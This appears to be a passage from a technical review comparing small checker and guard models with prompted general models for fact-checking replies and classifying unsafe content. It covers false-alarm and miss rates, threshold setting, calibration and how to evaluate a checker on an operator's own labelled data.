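Two studies nevertheless found little or no benefit from splitting. In *MiniCheck*, it hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy, and it changed the scores of seven small checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Si and colleagues tested ten models and found changes of between −0.2 and +0.5 points. Such small gains hardly justify making two to four times as many checks.

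Splitting answers into individual facts seems fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 facts that a language model had extracted from longer answers. One fact misstated the original, and 13 were unclear without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems, most of them minor, in 11 of 120 passages.

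Splitting a sentence into facts probably helps so little because it prevents some misses but adds false alarms, which accumulate over its facts as they do over a 30-fact reply.

The effect of splitting a claim into parts also depends on the evidence given for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared two ways of supplying that evidence. When each part came with its own evidence, splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on the PHEMEPlus dataset. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on PHEMEPlus and lowered macro-F1 by nearly 7 points on another dataset. A grounded fact-checker normally compares every fact with the same document, which is closer to the second arrangement.

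Oukelmoun and colleagues use HallDetect, a system that checks summaries, to argue for splitting texts before comparing them. When their encoder compared an entire summary with an entire news article, it caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 83% of its flags were right. When HallDetect split the summaries into claims and the articles into passages of different lengths, it caught at least 96% of the unfaithful summaries, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. On summaries of dialogue, about 21% to 22% of its flags were right.

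HallDetect flags a summary as soon as the evidence against one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it, so it catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues split the summaries and the articles at the same time, and they say they cannot separate the effects of the two splits. They have not yet compared HallDetect with MiniCheck.

The results do not really conflict, because HallDetect splits summaries of several sentences, while the other two studies split single claims, mostly one sentence long. An operator should therefore divide a long reply into sentences, but has little reason to divide every sentence further.

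GauntletScore also divides claims into parts, and it scored 76.5% on news summaries, compared with about 67% and 66% for the two decision models it contains. But it also uses the general model. Judging by the averages that Hobbs and Hinson report, this model alone scored only about two points below the whole system on news summaries. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from adding this stronger model rather than from splitting claims.

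### False alarms and misses

Few papers give the false-positive and miss rates behind their summary scores. For two of the small checkers, it is possible to calculate them from other figures. Seo and colleagues report separate F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, and ClearFacts contains 897 supported and 693 unsupported ones. Only one combination of mistakes fits these numbers:

| Checker | Macro-F1 | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
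|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 81.2 | about 21.5% | about 14.9% |
| ClearCheck, with reasoning | 83.8 | about 15.1% | about 17.1% |

ClearCheck has a better summary score than MiniCheck-7B because it raises far fewer false alarms, though it misses slightly more unsupported claims. At the airline's costs, ClearCheck's mistakes would cost about two cents less per reply. An operator for whom a miss costs much more might prefer MiniCheck-7B.

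The newer decision models in GauntletScore, by contrast, are more likely to miss an unsupported claim than to flag a supported one. According to Hobbs and Hinson, each misses about 33% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 11% of supported ones. If 2% of the airline's 100,000 daily replies were unsupported, such a checker would miss about 660 of them and raise about 10,780 false alarms a day, while the airline's reviewers can read only 4,200 flags.

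The general model was stricter than GauntletScore as a whole. It caught 2.0 percentage points more of the unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 2.7 points more of the supported ones. Their balanced accuracy differed by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

These rates come from difficult test claims at a single threshold, and a company's own replies may be easier to check. Still, none of these results suggests that switching to a larger model would be enough to meet the airline's requirement.

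### Claims a small checker can take over

A small checker is a reasonable choice for statements that it can check against a sentence or two of the source, such as "The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved travellers." Most claims in LLM-AggreFact are more like this than like the puzzles in HoVer, and small checkers have scored within a few points of the best general models on them.

A small checker's training matters more when a reply combines several documents. Suppose one page says bereaved travellers qualify for Fare K and another says Fare K tickets are not refundable. To check a reply about refunds for bereaved travellers, the model has to connect the two pages. FaithLens or ClearCheck would be a better candidate than MiniCheck-7B, although the software still has to supply both pages.

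Claims about tables and calculations should go to an ordinary program where possible, and otherwise to a general model. For example, a reply might say that the 90-day refund limit for a ticket bought on 11 November ends on 9 February. A program can count the days exactly, whereas even o1 with solved examples scored only 75.1 on CoverBench.

General models are also the better choice when a verdict depends on background knowledge or on how much rounding the company accepts, because solved examples can show them what to accept. They still make careless mistakes. Of the 68 errors by general models that Seo and colleagues confirmed, 47% came from missing a detail of the claim and 37% from misreading the evidence.

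## How often small and large models err in safety classification

On the few tests that include both, small guard models and prompted general models make roughly the same number of mistakes. These tests are harder to interpret than fact-checking tests, where the verdict depends on a document that everyone can read. A guard's verdict depends on a content policy, and the people who labelled the test often had a different policy in mind from the people who built the guard.

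### Right by one policy, wrong by another

When two guard models follow different policies, a test that scores both against the same label may mark one wrong for following its instructions. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading guard, that gives a request for a steamy love scene between two consenting adults as an example of safe content. In the same comparison, NVIDIA's standard prompt for one of its guards lists "Sexual", "Profanity" and "Immoral/Unethical" among 23 categories of unsafe content, so that guard could reasonably flag the same request.

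*GuardSet-X* (2025) introduces a benchmark based on written safety policies. It criticizes earlier tests for relying on improvised lists of risks, and adds that the same category can mean different things in different fields.

Some very low scores probably come from mismatches between the harms a classifier was built to detect and the harms in the test. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on harmful requests about finance, medicine and law. OpenAI's moderation service scored an F1 of 0.5 out of 100 on these prompts. About three quarters of the paper's harmful finance prompts concern fraud, whereas the moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. A service built around those categories is unlikely to flag a polite question about hiding losses.

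A guard can also score well on a test because it was trained on data from the same source. BeaverDam, a 7-billion-parameter guard trained on the BeaverTails dataset, scored 89.9 on the BeaverTails test but only 58.4 on replies from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 scored lower than BeaverDam on BeaverTails (68.0) but higher on HarmBench (84.5).

General models disagree about policy too. To label their data, Choi and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max put each item in one of 13 harm categories or mark it harmless. They kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category. One prompt asked how to press on the wrist in Durkan's test for carpal tunnel syndrome. Gemini called the question harmless, but Claude and Qwen classed it as unqualified professional advice. The majority vote therefore labels it harmful, and a guard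 that lets it through is counted as wrong.

### Fourteen guards and their false alarms

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters on 79,331 English prompts. The 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came first, with a recall of 83.97%. Two of the largest guards, Llama Guard 4 and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 67% and 75% of the harmful prompts.

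Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. But a guard that flagged everything would come first in such a ranking. The test contains 35,938 safe prompts, so the false-positive rates can be worked out from the published recall and precision:

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% |
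| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4 billion | 46.8% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first by flagging nearly half of the safe prompts. If the models were ranked by balanced accuracy, Nemotron Safety would be first, at 73%, and Qwen3Guard would be seventh, at 69%.

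Qwen3Guard appears twice because it has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted this label as unsafe. Counting it as safe drops Qwen3Guard from first place to tenth. Qwen3Guard then flags about 7% of safe prompts, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, so the two can be compared fairly, and Qwen3Guard catches nearly twice as many harmful prompts.

Whether Qwen3Guard scores better with "controversial" counted as safe or as unsafe depends on the test. In Harsh and colleagues' comparison, counting it as safe lowered F1 from 75.6 to 61.3. Liu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version on other datasets, where counting it as safe raised F1 on users' requests from 76.5 to 83.7 but lowered it on assistants' replies from 81.3 to 79.1. An operator therefore has to decide how its own policy treats "controversial" content before comparing Qwen3Guard with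 anything else.

The safe prompts in Harsh and colleagues' test differ from typical harmless traffic. They all come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. The researchers called a prompt safe if Google's Perspective API scored it no higher than 0.5 on each of seven kinds of toxicity. Their results for other cut-offs imply that about four fifths of these safe prompts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so many were borderline.

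That leaves about 7,500 prompts with scores of 0.3 or less. Qwen3Guard flagged roughly 25% of them, Nemotron Safety 9% and Granite Guardian 8%. At Qwen3Guard's rate, only about 3% of its flags would be correct if one prompt in a hundred were harmful.

Some of the misses also come from how the prompts were labeled. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the prompts about violence and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 12% of the profane ones. A company that allows swearing would not count the missed profane prompts as errors. The low recall of gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to explain this way, since it missed 64% of the violent prompts. But this model applies whatever policy its operator supplies, so its score also depends on how that policy is worded.

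Harsh and colleagues' figures show almost no relationship between a guard's size and its recall, although they describe larger guards as worse. The correlation is 0.21, which slightly favours larger guards but could easily be due to chance with only 14 models. Very small guards performed unevenly across types of harm. EthicalEye, an encoder with 270 million parameters, caught more harassment and profanity than any other guard but only 19% of the violent prompts.

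### Guards and general models on the same tests

Artificial Analysis compared specialist guards, OpenAI's moderation service, and two open general models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on 7,232 prompts. The general models received a short instruction to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and had several guards in the comparison, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

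The prompts came from three public datasets:

- **WildGuardTest** supplied 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some by language models.
- **ToxicChat** supplied 5,083 real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.
- **XSTest** supplied 450 prompts written for the test, including 250 harmless ones with alarming words.

The headline score averages F1 over the three sets with equal weight, so an XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. F1 also depends heavily on the share of harmful items in a set. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would score about 92 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are harmful, and about 70 on ToxicChat. The same guard would score 26 on traffic with 1% harmful prompts.

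Artificial Analysis also reports recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches, and specificity, the share of safe prompts that it allows. Some models caught more harmful prompts than others but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis recommends high specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, and high recall for uses such as clinical tools and child safety. It timed requests one at a time, so its latencies are closer to one user's wait than times measured in batches of eight.

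Artificial Analysis treats the gpt-oss results as exploratory because OpenAI supplies no classifier prompt for these models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests them with prompts that OpenAI wrote itself. It compares them with gpt-oss-safeguard, which is the same pair of models after further training to label content under a written policy. It also includes GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model:

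| Model | Every policy judged correctly | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

For the first column, each model received several policies at once and had to give the correct verdict under all of them. This is a strict measure because a model that was right 92% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 43% of the time.

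Further training raised this figure by 11 to 14 percentage points but improved F1 on the two public sets by only 3 to 4 points. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 still scored slightly higher than both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard.

Even the 20-billion-parameter version is larger than most dedicated checkers. Choi and colleagues tested smaller guards on the same two public sets. Their own 7-billion-parameter guard, ExpGuard, scored 77.3 on the moderation set and 74.7 on ToxicChat, while Llama Guard 3 scored 79.1 and 53.7. GPT-5 would therefore be a few points ahead of ExpGuard on both. The comparison is approximate, because the scores come from separate tests and OpenAI adapted its prompts to the datasets and had labelled one of them itself.

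A newer comparison favours the small guards. Wizwand's *Full-response Safety Guardrail Classification on BeaverTails (test)*, a table of scores compiled from other sources, gives these results from June 2026 for replies in BeaverTails:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 84.3 |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 67.7 |

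These scores are second-hand, but those for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are within 0.3 points of Choi and colleagues' results. The prompts for the two general models included no solved examples. Adding a few improved almost every general model in fact-checking, and might help here too by showing the model what the people who labelled the test counted as unsafe.

### When labelled examples beat a written policy

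OpenAI, which has used both approaches, explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy itself as input.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks if accuracy matters enough. It gives no figures for the difference, but Choi and colleagues' results show how much labels can help. When they left about 20,000 examples from finance, medicine and law out of ExpGuard's training, its F1 on prompts from those fields fell from 93.3 to 85.3.

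According to OpenAI, reasoning from a written policy works especially well in four situations:

- The harm is new or changing, so the policy has to change quickly.
- The subject is too nuanced for a small classifier.
- The operator has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.
- Accurate labels with reasons matter more than speed.

One of OpenAI's examples is a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. When the forum first introduces a rule about such posts, it has no labelled examples, so a model that reads a written policy is the obvious choice. After a year of moderators' decisions, the forum might have enough labels to train a small classifier that is cheaper and perhaps more accurate.

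The advice is to use a trained classifier for complex risks but a reasoning model for nuanced subjects. The choice probably depends on how many labelled examples are available. A small classifier can learn difficult distinctions if it has enough of them, but has little to learn from otherwise.

Na's finding that small guards gained nothing from writing out their reasoning is consistent with OpenAI's account, because those guards had learned one fixed set of labels, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard has to interpret rules it may never have seen. This flexibility takes a lot of computing. For some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning.

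### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Harmless items are far more common in real traffic than in tests, so a guard with a good F1 can still raise many false alarms. If half the items in a test are harmful, a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 67.

In an extreme case, WildGuard flagged 41% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, a set of human-labelled prompts, even though its F1 of 80.8 was among the best in Choi and colleagues' comparison. When Choi and colleagues raised its threshold until it flagged only 1% of the harmless prompts, it caught fewer than 5% of the harmful ones.

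Choi and colleagues therefore also measured recall at fixed false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. All the guards then raise the same share of false alarms, so the one with the highest recall is the best at that rate. These are their results for harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law, averaged over the three fields:

| Guard | F1 at its usual threshold | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
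|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard (7 billion) | 93.3 | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 84.4 | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version (7 billion) | 82.9 | 43.5% | 75.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 71.1 | 35.5% | 50.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 17.3 | 20.5% | 54.8% |

WildGuard and Aegis-Guard have almost the same F1 score, but WildGuard catches about 50% more harmful prompts when both are held to the stricter false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, if 1,000 of 100,000 daily prompts were harmful, each guard would raise 990 false alarms a day. WildGuard would catch 670 of the harmful prompts and Aegis-Guard 435.

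ShieldGemma has a very low F1 score on this test because its usual threshold is far too high. At that threshold, it missed 90% of the harmful prompts and flagged almost no harmless ones. At a lower threshold, with a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught more than half of the harmful prompts. The threshold is easy to change, but an operator who looked only at F1 would reject the model because of it.

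Setting the threshold this way can also remove an apparent advantage. On replies, ExpGuard seems much better than WildGuard:

| Replies about finance, medicine and law | ExpGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the usual threshold | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| False-positive rate at that threshold | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Miss rate at that threshold | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 64.2% | 64.2% |
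| Recall at 5% false positives | 86.6% | 82.0% |

Most of ExpGuard's 15-point lead in F1 comes from flagging more replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the two guards perform equally well. The training data from the three fields also made little difference here, since ExpGuard scored 92.0 on replies when trained without it.

On public safety tests, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was even lower. ExpGuard caught an average of 58% of harmful prompts, the highest of the eight guards tested on prompts. No guard caught more than 32% of harmful replies on average. A company that allows only one false alarm per hundred harmless replies would miss most of the harmful replies in these tests. People who try to evade a guard, the main concern behind Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, may get an even larger share past it.

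### Finance, medicine and law

Specialist language can hide a harmful request. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user asking for ways to obscure high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user may want to mislead investors or lenders. A guard model that doesn't recognize this meaning may classify the request as safe.

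The three fields were not equally difficult. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: ExpGuard | 86.5% | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| Prompts: WildGuard | 66.8% | 59.3% | 74.9% |
| Prompts: Llama Guard 3 | 48.3% | 21.4% | 36.9% |
| Replies: ExpGuard | 83.3% | 42.7% | 66.7% |
| Replies: WildGuard | 73.6% | 47.7% | 71.2% |
| Replies: Llama Guard 3 | 67.3% | 39.7% | 37.2% |

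All three guards caught fewer harmful prompts in medicine than in the other fields, which may be partly because it is less clear what should count as harmful in medicine. The three general models that labelled the data agreed on the exact category for 76% of the finance prompts but only 50% of the medical ones. Information about a medical procedure can help a nurse but endanger an untrained person, and a guard usually can't distinguish between the two.

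WildGuard did slightly better than ExpGuard on medical and legal replies, but these differences depend on very few replies. The published error rates are consistent with a test set of 204 harmless replies in finance, 187 in medicine and 124 in law. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore allows two false alarms in finance and one in each of the other fields, so a single unusual reply could change the recall considerably. At 5%, recall is more stable, and ExpGuard has higher recall than WildGuard in all three fields.

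ExpGuard also had an advantage on this test because Choi and colleagues created its specialist training data and the test questions in the same way, with GPT-4o writing prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia. Three general models labelled the test, which makes it a poor way to find out whether general models would do better. Several of the researchers work in banking and checked the finance labels by hand. Their verdicts agreed closely with the models' labels, but no doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal ones.

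Larger models still scored higher after specialist training. Choi and colleagues trained versions of ExpGuard with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, F1 rose from 89.6 to 95.3 on specialist prompts and from 77.9 to 87.7 on public prompts, but by only one point on specialist replies. The 1.5-billion-parameter version beat the much larger WildGuard on specialist prompts and replies but trailed it by 6 to 9 points on the public tests. An operator with a narrow subject could start with a very small guard, while one with mixed traffic has more reason to pay for a larger one.

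### Harmless text that looks dangerous

False alarms often affect people with a good reason to discuss a sensitive subject. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless medical prompts in Choi and colleagues' test. The original Llama Guard flagged none of them but missed 75% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 was in between, wrongly flagging 16% of the harmless prompts and missing 40% of the harmful ones.

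XSTest measures this problem with its 250 harmless prompts, but a low false-positive rate there is no guarantee of a low rate elsewhere:

| Guard | Harmless prompts flagged, XSTest | Harmless prompts flagged, Aegis 2.0 | Harmful prompts missed, Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 41.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.2% | 6.5% | 34.9% |
| ExpGuard | 10.8% | 24.5% | 13.0% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 17.2% | 9.0% | 38.1% |
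| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 35.2% | 35.0% | 12.9% |

WildGuard flagged only 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, but it had the highest false-positive rate of the five models on Aegis 2.0. XSTest prompts are short and have obvious trigger words, so a guard can learn to recognize the pattern. Aegis 2.0 covers a broader set of categories, and a false alarm there may just mean that WildGuard applies a stricter policy than the people who labelled the set.

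GLiGuard, from Zaratiana and colleagues, showed the reverse pattern, with good average scores but a poor score on XSTest replies. Neither an average score nor the XSTest score alone can predict how many of a company's customers will encounter false alarms.

Aegis-Guard comes in a defensive version, which counts content marked "needs caution" as unsafe, and a permissive version, which counts it as safe. On XSTest, switching from the defensive to the permissive version lowered false alarms from 35.2% to 20.8% and raised misses only from 10.5% to 12.0%. On the specialist prompts, however, the same switch raised misses from 22% to 48%. A policy that works for general conversation can therefore be far too lenient in a specialist field.

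### Languages other than English

Harsh et al. and Choi et al. tested guards only in English. Guards for other languages exist, but there is little independent evidence of how well they work. NVIDIA offers an 8-billion-parameter guard, trained on synthetic data, for nine languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Thai.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, from labindex, reports that a newer 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA guard was 96.5% accurate on a 12-language version of the Aegis test and 88.8% accurate on RTP-LX, another multilingual set. NVIDIA trained the guard on 12 languages and expects it to work in about 140 others without specific training.

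A high average accuracy can hide poor performance in one language. If a guard were right 98% of the time in eleven languages and 80% in a twelfth, its average would still be 96.5%. Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, so a guard with the same accuracy in two languages could have mostly misses in one and mostly false alarms in the other.

Small encoders may lose the most outside English, as the weak multilingual results of the GLiNER Guard models suggest.

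OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages on exam questions rather than safety classification, so the scores are not error rates for a guard. At its highest reasoning setting, the 20-billion-parameter version answered 81.9% correctly in Spanish, 63.5% in Swahili and 52.6% in Yoruba. A model that often misunderstands exam questions in Yoruba will probably misunderstand some threats in Yoruba too, however clearly the operator writes the policy. A company with many customers who use a language where the model scores poorly should measure false alarms and misses separately for that language.

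### Can a guard's score be read as a probability?

A guard's scores must be calibrated for an operator to set a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. Choi and colleagues measured calibration by averaging the gaps between each guard's confidence scores and its accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated guard would have an average gap of zero.

On the specialist prompts, ExpGuard's gap was 5.4 percentage points, WildGuard's 11.7, Llama Guard 3's 19.7 and ShieldGemma's 43.3. ShieldGemma's large gap fits its other results, in which it gave harmful prompts low scores even though the scores often distinguished them from harmless ones.

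Good calibration on one dataset often doesn't carry over to another. Llama Guard 3 had a calibration gap of 1.2 points on HarmBench prompts, but 25.6 on BeaverTails replies and 34.2 on SafeRLHF, a related set. These differences probably also reflect policy, since a guard that is confident a reply is safe counts as wrongly confident when the test labels the reply harmful under a stricter rule.

A low gap on a test also does not make the scores right for live traffic, because harmful items are much rarer there. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Its scores can be corrected by converting them to odds:

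true odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item in the test is harmful. If only 1% of live items are harmful, the odds become 9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.09, which is a probability of 8%. This assumes that live harmful and harmless items resemble those in the test.

If the airline's 2.4% threshold also applied to harmful content and 1% of items were harmful, the equivalent score would be about 0.71. Applying a threshold of 0.024 to the uncorrected score would flag many items with only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being harmful.

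## Testing a checker on your own data and keeping it reliable

A small checker can beat a general model on one set of medical claims and lose to it on another. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, trained versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two such sets. Experts wrote the claims in SciFact, while those in HealthVer come from real health queries. Each claim is paired with evidence from medical research, and the model has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Each version of Mistral-7B learned from 1,008 examples. GPT-4o received only instructions. These are the macro-F1 scores:

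| Model | SciFact | HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-7B trained on SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B trained on HealthVer | 69.3 | 65.2 |

Mistral-7B cost about $0.03 per 1,000 verdicts, while GPT-4o cost $1.30, or 44.5 times as much. An operator who saw only the SciFact scores would surely have chosen Mistral-7B, but on claims like those in HealthVer it would have scored nearly 9 points lower than GPT-4o.

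### What the small model had learned

In SciFact's training data, all 243 examples labelled "not enough information" had an empty evidence field, and no other example did. The test data had the same pattern. A model could therefore get this label right just by detecting the empty field, and every model that Kumar trained on SciFact scored a perfect 100 on it. In HealthVer, claims with this label come with evidence that is on topic but inconclusive, and Mistral-7B's F1 on the label fell to 20. An encoder trained on SciFact gave the label to only one of the 727 claims that should have had it.

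Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model picks up a feature that happens to predict the labels in its training data but has little to do with the task. SciFact marks the sentences in each abstract that bear on a claim, and Kumar followed the usual practice of giving the model only those sentences, so the field was blank when a claim had none. Giving the model whole abstracts would probably have avoided the problem.

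The shortcut also explains Mistral-7B's lead on SciFact. On the other two labels, its F1 averages about 83, against 87 for GPT-4o.

Kumar argues that the blanks caused the collapse, rather than a difference in subject matter, because the version trained on HealthVer did much better in the other direction, scoring 69.3 on SciFact. That is still 16 points below GPT-4o, so some of the loss probably comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a checker was trained on and the data it is used on. Training on the right kind of data clearly helps, since Mistral-7B scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on HealthVer's own test after training on the 1,008 HealthVer examples.

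MiniCheck-7B performed poorly under distribution shift in finance. *FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Fin-Fact, a set of financial claims, and found a precision of 85% but a recall of only 39%. The paper counts supported claims as positives, so MiniCheck-7B wrongly flagged about 61% of them. Judging by its overall accuracy, it passed only about one in ten unsupported claims. If it wrongly flagged the airline's good replies at the same 61% rate, it would flag about 60,000 of the 98,000 every day.

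Sharma and colleagues then trained the checker further on 14,304 financial examples that language models had generated, for instance by changing a number in a company's accounts. The share of supported claims that it wrongly flagged fell from 42% to 15% on a test made in the same way, but only from 61% to 53% on Fin-Fact.

### Collecting replies

An operator can avoid such surprises by testing the checker on replies from its own assistant, each with the question and document the checker would receive. The sample has to include replies that the current checker passed, because any errors it missed are among them.

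In *Catching One in Five*, a study of an automated ordering service, the service's automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. *Catching One in Five* attributes the missed defects mostly to the software around the checking model. In a set of 220 conversations, the model's notes mentioned a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An operator should therefore test the whole system, including the code that acts on the checker's verdict.

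Bad replies are rare, so a purely random sample is expensive to label. If 2% of replies are bad, the airline has to label about 5,000 to find 100 bad ones. When two people each spend 100 seconds on every reply, the labeling takes 278 hours and costs about $8,300 at $30 an hour.

Sampling flagged and passed replies separately can save money. Suppose the checker flags 6,700 of 100,000 replies. People label 300 of the flagged replies and find 81 bad, which suggests that about 1,800 of all the flagged replies are bad. They then label 300 of the 93,300 passed replies and find none bad. But as many as 1% of the passed replies, or 933, could be bad, in which case recall would be only 1,800 ÷ 2,733, or 66%.

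Extra labels are most useful just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. If people label one in ten replies from that range and one in a thousand of the rest, each bad reply they find counts as ten in the first group and a thousand in the second. People still need to label some of the lowest-scoring replies, because a checker can give a bad reply a very low score.

The operator can also write more bad replies, for example by changing a date in a good one. But something other than whether the document supports the reply may then give away which ones are bad, as the blank did in SciFact. The operator can check for this by training a simple classifier on the replies without their documents. If it still separates good from bad, there is such a giveaway.

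### Labelling them

Two people should label each reply separately, without seeing the checker's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend items from a catalogue, reports that its labelling form showed the model's verdict, which biases people towards agreeing with it.

Even careful readers disagree. When Seo and colleagues had two readers assess each of their 344 disputed claims, the readers' answers matched on only 52.4% in the first round. A second look resolved some of these disagreements, but many claims remained ambiguous. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also disagreed more often on ambiguous claims, giving the same verdict on 69% of them compared with 85% of the clear ones.

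The labellers should therefore have a third option, "ambiguous". If the same doubt keeps coming up, such as whether "about three months" is acceptable for a 90-day limit, the company can write a rule and relabel those replies. It should report results on the remaining ambiguous replies separately, because forcing them into "good" or "bad" would add errors like those that changed the ranking of models in Seo and colleagues' benchmark.

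### Comparing the two candidates fairly

The operator next divides the labelled replies into a tuning part and a test part, then uses the tuning part to choose each model's threshold and prompt, and the test part only to measure the final choice. Kumar tried nine combinations of training settings for Mistral-7B, and their scores on the tuning data ranged from 74.5 to 88.4. The best of many attempts usually does best partly by luck, so its score on the data used to select it is likely to be too high.

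Closely related replies belong in the same part. Kim and colleagues made sure that no fake reference in one public part of HALLMARK, their test of citation checkers, was based on a genuine reference in the other. The airline could similarly keep all replies about one page together.

The test replies should also be newer than the tuning replies. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes the general point that splitting data by date shows how a classifier will do on future data, while splitting it at random does not. The airline could tune on replies from March to May and test on those from June.

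The general model needs examples from the tuning data too. In Kumar's comparison, Mistral-7B had 1,008 labelled examples and GPT-4o had none, so the results cannot separate the effect of using a dedicated model from the effect of having seen examples. Solved examples improved nearly every general model in Seo and colleagues' tests. The operator should take these examples from the tuning part of the data, because a test example would give away an answer.

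Prompt wording matters as much as the threshold. Kim and colleagues tested four wordings with four models on 150 references. Each model's false-positive rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points depending on the wording, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Both candidates should then check the same test replies. Replies that both get right or both get wrong cannot show which is better, so only the disagreements matter. On SciFact's 450 test claims, Mistral-7B was right and GPT-4o wrong 48 times, and the reverse happened 40 times. McNemar's test compares these two counts:

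(|48 − 40| − 1)² ÷ (48 + 40) = 0.56

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if the result exceeds 3.84. Here p is 0.46, so two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large in 46% of such tests. The 2.8-point lead in macro-F1 could easily be due to chance. To reach significance, Mistral-7B would have needed to be right in about 54 of the 88 disagreements.

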